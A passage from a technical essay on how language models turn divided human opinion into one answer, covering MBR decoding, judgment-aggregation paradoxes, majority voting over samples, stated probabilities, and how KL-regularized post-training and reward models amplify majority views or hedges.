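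To see how often this happens, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidate replies, each containing several kinds of response, such as a question and an offer, or a list and a paragraph. They checked whether MBR's choice from the whole set matched its choice from only the replies of that kind. The two matched in 36% of cases with one common similarity score and 48% with another. Adjusting the scores so that each reply is compared mainly with others of its kind raised those rates and improved results on ordinary instruction-following tests.

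MBR computes an expected error for its chosen reply, which can partly make up for what the reply leaves out. Under squared gaps, MBR would give a neutral reply both in the divided city and in a town with 6 supporters and 94 neutral residents, but the expected error would be 0.90 in the city and 0.06 in the town. Daheim and colleagues show that a system can use this expected error to decide when to abstain. A model could also use it to detect when a middle answer would misrepresent a divided public.

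Language also allows a kind of answer that image restoration doesn't. A sharp picture of the number plate has to show a 3 or an 8, but a sentence can give a 60% probability that the character is an 8 and a 40% probability that it is a 3. Eikema and colleagues note that an answer between clusters may be appropriate if it names both possibilities. The theorems about error and realism compare restored pictures with real ones, so they don't settle how good a reply can be when it reports the spread of opinions instead of expressing one.

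### Contradictions between linked questions

Restoration software calculates the average picture one pixel at a time. The half-faded character appears because the pixels depend on each other. The strokes on the left of an 8 are either all present or all absent. Opinions depend on each other in much the same way.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges hearing a contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. The judges answer as follows:

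| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The court finds that there was a contract and a breach, which together make the defendant liable, yet it also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court votes only on contract and breach and derives liability from those answers, but wins if the court votes only on liability.

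The problem remains even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three reject the sacrifice, even though each condition has the support of two of them.

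List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every rational combination of individual views, treat all members and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. The problem is therefore not specific to majority voting. Averaging can also produce inconsistent results. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. The average estimates are 103,000 euros and 30 million workers, which multiply to 3,090 billion euros, but the average estimate of the total is about 3,016 billion. A model that gave the average view on each question separately could contradict itself in this way even if every person it drew on was consistent.

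Adopting one person's whole set of views avoids the contradiction. If the court adopts all of Judge 1's views, its findings are consistent because Judge 1's are. List and Pettit treat this as giving one member authority over the others, which violates equal treatment. Choosing the judge by lot restores equal treatment in one sense, since each has a one-in-three chance of deciding the case. The court would then find the defendant liable one time in three, and its reasons would always support its finding.

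The court has to draw one judge for the whole case. If it drew a new judge for each question, its three answers would contradict each other with a probability of 13/27, or about 48%. A language model that samples a new view in every conversation runs the same risk. A user who asked it about the contract, the breach and the liability in three separate chats could easily get contradictory answers, even though each answer came from someone with consistent views. To stay coherent, the model would have to keep to one person's outlook across all related questions, and it is often hard to know in advance which questions are related.

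MBR can also stay consistent if each candidate is one person's whole set of views and similarity is the number of answers two sets share. The result is then the set that shares the most answers with the others on average. The three judges would tie, because any two of them differ on exactly two answers.

Disagreement doesn't always make the majority's views contradictory. List and Pettit cite a theorem for groups whose members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so the majority's views are consistent. A town whose disagreements all ran along one line from more car-friendly to less would avoid the dilemma. The three judges can't form such a line because each is alone on one question.

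A group can also stay consistent by endorsing less. With three linked propositions, it is enough to accept only what more than two thirds of the members accept. The group then takes no position on anything else. In the contract case, no more than two of the three judges support any proposition or its denial, so the court would make no finding at all.

### Realism across all questions and within each one

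In the perception-distortion theorem, realism is a property of all the outputs taken together, whereas distributional pluralism is a requirement on the answers to each question. A model can be perfectly realistic in the theorem's sense and still fail that requirement completely.

Suppose 70% of a town's residents would say yes to a new tram line and 30% would say yes to a parking charge. A model always answers yes about the tram and no about parking. If the two questions are equally common, half of the model's answers are yes, the same share as among residents. An observer who saw one answer without its question could only guess at random whether it came from the model or a resident, so the model is perfectly realistic by the standard of the image theorem. Yet it gives every user the majority view. An observer who knew the question was about the tram could identify the source correctly 65%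 of the time from a single answer. With twenty answers from the same source, the observer would almost always be right, because twenty randomly chosen residents would all say yes less than once in a thousand tries.

The closer counterpart of distributional pluralism is the stricter standard of Cohen and colleagues, who judge realism separately for each damaged image.

The two standards are equivalent if each reply shows which question it answers, as "Yes, the city should build the tram line" does, and the model always answers the question it was asked. An observer could then sort a large pile of replies by topic, so a pile that matched the residents' replies as a whole would also have to match them on each topic. The loophole exists when an evaluator reduces replies to bare stances, such as "yes" or "no", and pools them across prompts.

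Faria and Smith observe that fitting one model to all prompts at once sacrifices accuracy on individual prompts for good average performance. Pooled figures can also be misleading about individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected 64 answers from a small language model to each of 198 hard science questions and recorded the margin by which it favoured the option it chose. Over the whole test, very large margins were 5.9 percentage points more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, there was no clear difference, so the margin would not have helped anyone pick out the right answer to a particular question.

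### How averaging helps when there is a fact

Whether closing the streets would reduce road accidents is a factual question, so an estimate can be in error in the ordinary sense. Suppose four residents estimate that accidents would fall by 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and a later study finds a fall of 22%. The average estimate is 30%, which is off by 8 points and has a squared error of 64. The residents' own squared errors are 144, 4, 64 and 1,444, an average of 414. The average estimate was therefore much more accurate than the residents typically were, though the resident who answered 20% was closer.

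An exact identity explains the difference. Let t be the truth, eᵢ the estimate of person i, and a the average of the estimates. Each person's error splits into two parts:

eᵢ − t = (eᵢ − a) + (a − t).

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term is 2(a − t) times the average of (eᵢ − a), which is zero because the estimates lie around their own average. What remains, after rearranging, is

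(a − t)² = average of (eᵢ − t)² − average of (eᵢ − a)².

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the mean individual error minus the spread of the estimates. In the example, the mean individual error is 414 and the spread is 350, so the crowd's squared error is 64. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published the identity in 1994, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it line by line, for weighted averages as well. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that the crowd's squared error can never exceed the mean individual error, because the spread is never negative.

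A model that repeated the estimate of a randomly chosen resident would have an expected squared error of 414, more than six times the squared error of the average. The image theory's factor of two doesn't apply because it assumes that the truth is distributed like another draw, which isn't guaranteed for estimates from a crowd. If all four residents had answered 60%, the spread would be zero, and the average would be exactly as wrong as each estimate.

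The identity holds for any set of numbers, but the benefit depends on people making different mistakes. The statistician Francis Galton reported a favourable case in 1907. About 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List add that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would have left that median unchanged but could have ruined an average.

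Language models offer less variety. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events and found that several leading models made nearly the same predictions. They tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among the models, and the best team included four different models. Removing Grok 4 from that team worsened its forecasts the most because Grok 4's forecasts were the least similar to the others', even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference.

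### Majority voting over sampled answers

Many factual answers are names, options or formulas, which can't be averaged. Developers often use majority voting for these, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, usually reasoning step by step, and a program returns the most common final answer.

The argument for voting goes back to Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But when each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

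Repeated answers from one model are independent draws from the same distribution, so with enough of them, voting almost always returns the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), voting still raised accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points in early tests, although later work found that the gain shrinks as a model's single answers improve.

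On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna compared single answers with votes over 64 answers for two small models. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the science questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting greatly increased the chance of a correct answer on a few questions. Both models were usually wrong even without voting, so the figures don't describe the strongest current systems.

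Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, but it also makes them less frequent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so nothing else differed between the two modes. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51%. A vote can't discard errors that coincide. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. On the maths set, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement in both modes. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but across 280 combinations of method,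 model and test, none reliably beat a plain vote.

Polling several models helps only if their mistakes differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models that was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such overlap costs. If γ is the correlation between votes, n voters produce a vote share about as stable as that of

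n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. When the models are different enough, voting can work well: *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a reward model trained to check reasoning steps.

### Random guesses and stated probabilities

On a factual question, a single random draw amounts to a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differences between the dates showed that the model didn't know, but a person who asked only once would have received a precise date with no sign of doubt.

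Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses partly to the first phase of training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to invent an answer for at least a fifth of birthdays, since no pattern lets it work out a date it has barely seen. Most tests then reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Their *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) makes the same case. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%.

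Stating a probability avoids the guess. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that closing the streets would reduce accidents. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and measure the squared difference between the reply and the truth, a measure that forecasters call the Brier score. The possible replies then compare as follows:

| Reply | Chance of a correct yes or no | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
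| Random draw: "yes" 70% of the time | 58% | 0.42 |
| Most likely answer: always "yes" | 70% | 0.30 |
| "There is a 70% chance" | Doesn't apply | 0.21 |

The stated probability is the posterior mean of a truth that must be either 0 or 1, so it has the least error and the random draw has exactly twice as much. A value of 0.7 would be a grey smear in a picture, but in a sentence it is more useful than a bare yes to someone deciding whether to spend money on the scheme.

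The advantage survives a moderately wrong figure. If the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so a model has the least error when it states the true chance. In the example, any figure above 40% and below 100% has less error than a flat yes. An overconfident model that stated 95% would score 0.27, and one that stated 10% would score 0.57, which is worse than a random draw.

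Finding the figure is the hard part. The share of people who believe a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true when most of them know little about it, and the share of a model's own answers that agree can be just as poor. Bahuguna found that on the questions where the sampled answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 53% of the time for one model and 29% for the other. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) distinguishes how often an answer occurs from the probability that a claim is true, and a model trained to reproduce one may still get the other wrong.

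Models can also state a probability when asked, but the figure is often too high. *Position* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make this overconfidence worse. It recommends scoring stated confidence so that the model earns the most reward when the figure is accurate. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that asking for probabilities across all the candidate answers that add up to 100% reduced errors on several tests, but increased them for one small model on a set of olympiad problems. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that better prompts alone don't reliably fix overconfidence, but combining repeated sampling with stated confidence can help.

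Words such as "probably" are a weaker substitute for a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such words in much the same order as people, but attach poorly calibrated probabilities to them. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" at face value may therefore misjudge the odds.

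## How post-training turns many views into one answer

Post-training aims to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every response if training succeeds perfectly. The solution shows why a model trained on a divided public's judgments tends to give everyone the same answer, and when that answer is a hedge.

### The formula for a perfectly trained model

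Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the trained model's own responses, so training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Both sums weight each response by π(y), which lets us merge them:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

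The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between the trained model and this new distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

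π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reaches the optimum in the same way. In a comparison of two responses, A and B, the total Z cancels:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β].

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. A small β makes that factor very large.

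### From an 80/20 split to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied the formula to raters who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the formula raises the odds to the power 1/β, so the probability of A is proportional to

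π_ref(A) × p^(1/β),

and the probability of B to π_ref(B) × (1 − p)^(1/β). The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that finds A and B equally likely, the trained model's odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so it gives A 99.9999% of the time.

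Narrower splits also grow. The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer that most raters prefer, again with a flat reference model, meaning one that finds every answer equally likely:

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 53/47 | 53% | 77% | over 99.99% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

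The 53/47 row is the poll on car-free streets if the 10 neutral residents divide evenly between the two sides.

With β at 1, the model matches the raters exactly, but only because the reference model gives each answer equally often. If the reference model gave the answer that 80% of raters prefer only 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 31% of the time. A strong penalty therefore avoids amplifying the majority view but preserves more of the reference model's own leanings.

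Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which applies a single weight, β, to two terms. The first favours responses that are likely under the reference model, which keeps the text fluent, and the second favours entropy, or variety. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from the reference therefore also weakens the only term that rewards variety. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight.

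*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in the same way and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The formula does keep the probability of every response the reference model can produce above zero, but a view can meet that condition and still reach only one user in a million. The two papers disagree mainly about what counts as collapse. Without any penalty, the optimum would give the best-scoring response every time, so the penalty does reduce collapse, but very little at the usual weights.

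Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. A model that favours the majority filters out such errors, much as a majority vote would. In the experiments, Soft Preference Learning worked best at a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. But the formula amplifies the majority equally whether the disagreement comes from error or from a conflict of values.

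### Small gaps in reward and inherited odds

The same exponential turns tiny differences in reward into huge differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, the response with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores are estimates, and an error of 0.1 would have the same effect as a real difference in quality.

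The second finding is that when two responses have equal rewards, the perfectly trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them, because the exponential factors cancel. If the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, the trained model still prefers the first by 9 to 1, whatever the value of β. A reward that treats two views as equally acceptable therefore doesn't make the model present them equally often.

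When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two good answers, one with a higher reward and the other more likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at a β of about 0.132. In the trained models, the switch happened somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

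GX-Chen and colleagues found a stronger collapse than the formula predicts when they trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Under the formula, the trained model should have kept the reference model's odds for each number. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, it instead settled on a single number, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. Their correction, MARA, raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and models trained with it kept producing both numbers.

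The path that training takes may explain the difference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner without a KL penalty. They find that the log of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model outputs 1 with probability 60%, 2 with probability 30% and something wrong otherwise, and only the wrong outputs earn nothing. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers are 0.1 above average. But the update for 1 is 0.06 and the update for 2 is 0.03, because the model produces 1 twice as often. The more common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

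This drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward then approaches the reward for the two correct answers. A KL penalty also opposes the drift, though weakly when β is small. Sinha and colleagues observed the drift on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, where a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region even with an added incentive for variety. The formula and the equation can both be right, because the formula describes where perfect training would end, while the equation covers how a learner changes during training.

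### Why reversing the penalty doesn't help

KL divergence is asymmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses, so a response that the model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows large when the trained model stops giving a response that the reference model often gives. Textbooks describe forward KL as "mass covering", and some developers have adopted it in the hope of keeping answers diverse.

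A language model is flexible enough to match a target distribution with several peaks whether training minimises the forward or the reverse divergence, so the result depends on the shape of the target. The textbook description applies to fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a fixed target with several peaks. In that case, minimising the forward divergence spreads the curve over all the peaks, while minimising the reverse divergence puts it on one.

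GX-Chen and colleagues show that maximising reward with a forward penalty isn't equivalent to minimising a forward divergence from any fixed target. It has its own optimum:

π\*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. The best response has the smallest denominator, so its probability rises by the largest factor. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 0.1 apart and β is 0.001, the better one gets about 99.5% of the probability. That is less extreme than odds of 10⁴³ to one, but few users would notice the difference. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the reference model's odds between them again stay the same.

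Minimising a true forward divergence from the usual optimum wouldn't help either. This would amount to training the model on samples from that optimum, and in the 80/20 case 99.9999% of those samples would express the majority view.

### When the best-scoring answer is a hedge

The formula changes the probabilities of responses that the reference model can already produce. It doesn't blend them into new responses, so post-training doesn't average people's views the way restoration software computes a posterior mean. With a small β, post-training concentrates probability on a single response and so finds a mode. The model then gives a middle position only if a reply expressing it earns the highest reward.

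In the street poll, suppose that each of the 48 supporters and 42 opponents gives a reply on their own side a rating of 1, a reply on the other side 0 and a hedge h. The 10 neutral residents give the hedge 1 and a reply on either side 0.5. If the reward is the average rating, then

- support earns 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.53
- opposition earns 0.42 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.47
- the hedge earns 0.90h + 0.10.

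If partisans find a hedge fairly acceptable, with h at 0.6, it earns 0.64 and beats both sides. If h is 0.4, it earns 0.46 and comes last. With a flat reference model, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Setting | Support | Hedge | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.6, β = 0.1 | 22% | 66% | 12% |
| h = 0.6, β = 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| h = 0.4, β = 0.1 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
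| h = 0.4, β = 0.01 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.01, nearly every user gets the hedge in one case and the majority view in the other, even though the residents' opinions about the streets are the same in both. The hedge and support tie when 0.90h + 0.10 = 0.53, so the switch happens near h = 0.48. Raising h from 0.45 to 0.50 increases the hedge's share of replies from 8% to 88%.

No row matches the poll's 48/10/42 split, and no other β would match it for any h between 0 and 1. A β of about 0.45 gives the poll's ratio of support to opposition, but the hedge then appears more often than the poll's 10%, even if partisans rate it 0.

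At h = 0.5, ratings fall in a straight line as a reply moves away from the rater's own position, so the best-scoring reply is the median view, which in this poll is neutral. Below about h = 0.48, partisans dislike a hedge enough that the larger side's view scores best instead.

Hedges should also be most common on the questions that divide people most evenly, as long as raters tolerate them. In a town with 80 supporters, 20 opponents and nobody neutral, a supportive answer would earn 0.80, so a hedge would win only if h exceeded 0.80. In an evenly split town, neither side could earn more than 0.50, so a hedge would win with any h above 0.50.

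With a forward penalty, the same answers would still be the most likely. At β = 0.01, the hedge would get 95% of the probability when h is 0.6, and support would get 90% when h is 0.4. A reference model that rarely hedges wouldn't make much difference either. With the usual penalty and β = 0.01, the hedge leads support by 0.11 when h is 0.6, enough to overcome reference odds of almost 60,000 to 1 against it.

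The rewards could also differ from what raters think of a hedge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges on features such as length, flattery and vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39% of evaluations overall and in more than half of those on vagueness. Where people's ratings put h close to the switch, an error in the reward model could change which answer users get.

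### Raters the reward model cannot tell apart

The calculation assumed that residents gave numerical ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons that don't record who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, values, mood and instructions.

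Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. If 80% of users would rather not see it, as in the earlier 80/20 case, then at β = 0.1 the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million replies. Yet the information is a small nuisance to most users and could determine whether the others can afford college.

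Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count. This measure, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule, is the average probability that a rater prefers a response to another from the pool. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, the win rate it predicts for each response, averaged over the pool, must equal the actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the response with the highest score must also have the highest actual average win rate.

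Assume that residents always choose the reply they would rate higher. Supporters then rank support first, the hedge second and opposition last, while opponents have the reverse order. Neutral residents prefer the hedge and divide evenly between the two sides. The win rates are as follows:

| Reply | Against support | Against the hedge | Against opposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | – | 48% | 53% | 50.5% |
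| Hedge | 52% | – | 58% | 55% |
| Oppose | 47% | 42% | – | 44.5% |

The hedge wins for any h between 0 and 1, because partisans rank it second and make the same choices whether they find it nearly ideal or barely better than the other side's answer. The fitted reward model scores the hedge about 0.12 above support, so at β = 0.01 the trained model hedges more than 99.99% of the time. If h were 0.4, average ratings would have favoured support instead.

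Comparisons lose this kind of information in general. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average rating using comparisons alone. The Borda count gives that ranking when people's hidden differences are equally spread for every response, but it fails when a few people care far more about one response than others do, as with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving less weight to strong feelings isn't always a fault.

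Halpern and colleagues report an old criticism of Borda's rule, that it favours bland options many people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. If the poll were 51 in support, 10 neutral and 39 opposed, a majority would prefer support to either alternative, yet the hedge would have the higher Borda count, 55% against 53.5%. If developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do, the reward model ranks responses by how many of these majority votes they win, and support would come first.

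The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the pool. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards. Suppose the pool in the 51/10/39 town contains five wordings of the hedge, which residents like equally, and one reply for each side. Support then has an average win rate of 51.8% and each hedge has 51.7%, so support wins. The hedge loses because it appears in more versions, even though the residents' preferences have not changed.

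Siththaranjan and colleagues observed hidden criteria being blended in a real dataset. Some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the combined data didn't record which instruction each rater had followed. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher on 52% of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did so on 4%. The model trained on both did so on 25%, a compromise between the two criteria that neither group of raters had been asked to make.

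### Typicality bias and how much it explains

Raters may also push a model towards one answer without disagreeing about anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias, and they measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base model. In their account,

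reward = true quality + α × log π_ref(y) + noise,

where a positive α means that raters favour typical text of equal quality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among responses of equal quality, the trained model raises the reference model's odds to the power γ, which has the same effect on whole responses as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

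Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same rating for correctness. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful, and their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When a response went from one standard deviation less typical than the other to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these, so not all of the evidence concerns human raters. Typical responses may also be clearer or better written, which matching on correctness does not rule out.

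The size of the effect depends on the length of the response, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α, at 0.57, from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, α should therefore be divided by 100. At β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, equivalent to a temperature of 0.95. At β = 0.01, it is 1.57, equivalent to 0.64. The bias still narrows the output, but much less than if α were 0.57 for the whole response. In that case, at β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and a 60/40 preference in the reference model would become 94/6.

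Typicality bias is more like an input to the training objective than an alternative explanation. It creates a small gap in reward between answers that would otherwise tie, and a low β magnifies it along with every other gap. Zhang and colleagues say that it worsens the algorithmic causes of collapse. Collapse can also happen without it. In the experiment with 1 and 2, a simple program supplied the rewards, and the model still settled on one number. On questions such as the street policy, raters' disagreement already separates the rewards. The bias probably matters most where many responses are equally good, as in jokes and stories. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, a prompt that asks for several responses with their probabilities, works without retraining the model.

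Neither the objective nor typicality bias explains all of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related models through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. One model lost most of its variety during DPO, as the theory would suggest, but the other lost it during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward and no comparisons between responses. A third model, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94% of its variety. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward divergence, with the example responses as the target, so a model that narrows at this stage may be copying examples that are all alike.

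## What tests of models show

In theory, a post-trained model gives nearly every user the same answer, but that answer could be a hedge, one side's view or a reply that sets out both sides. Early tests found mostly replies that set out both sides. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a small Llama 2 base model with the chat model post-trained from it. They asked each model 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, five times per question, and had GPT-4 label every response "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

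Most of the base model's responses said yes or no, and repeated answers to a question often differed. The chat model mostly presented both sides, in responses more than ten times as long, and was much more consistent. The share of words that two responses to the same question had in common rose from 17% to 36%. Post-training had reduced variety across samples and increased it within a single response, moving the model away from distributional pluralism and towards Overton pluralism.

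Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, when the base response contained material that the chat response lacked, GPT-4 usually rated that material unhelpful. But a "both" answer isn't always appropriate. One of the 434 questions asked whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving both sides equal room there would be false balance.

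### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for sameness in responses to a much wider range of requests. From a public collection of chatbot conversations, they gathered 26,070 queries with many acceptable answers, such as requests for mottos, metaphors and product descriptions. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per query from each. They then converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the similarity between embeddings. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

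Among the 25 models that the paper reports in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These scores are less striking against a better baseline. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and often a length, even if their ideas are unrelated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took pairs of the original responses that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and measured their similarity. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.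 It also persists in newer models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

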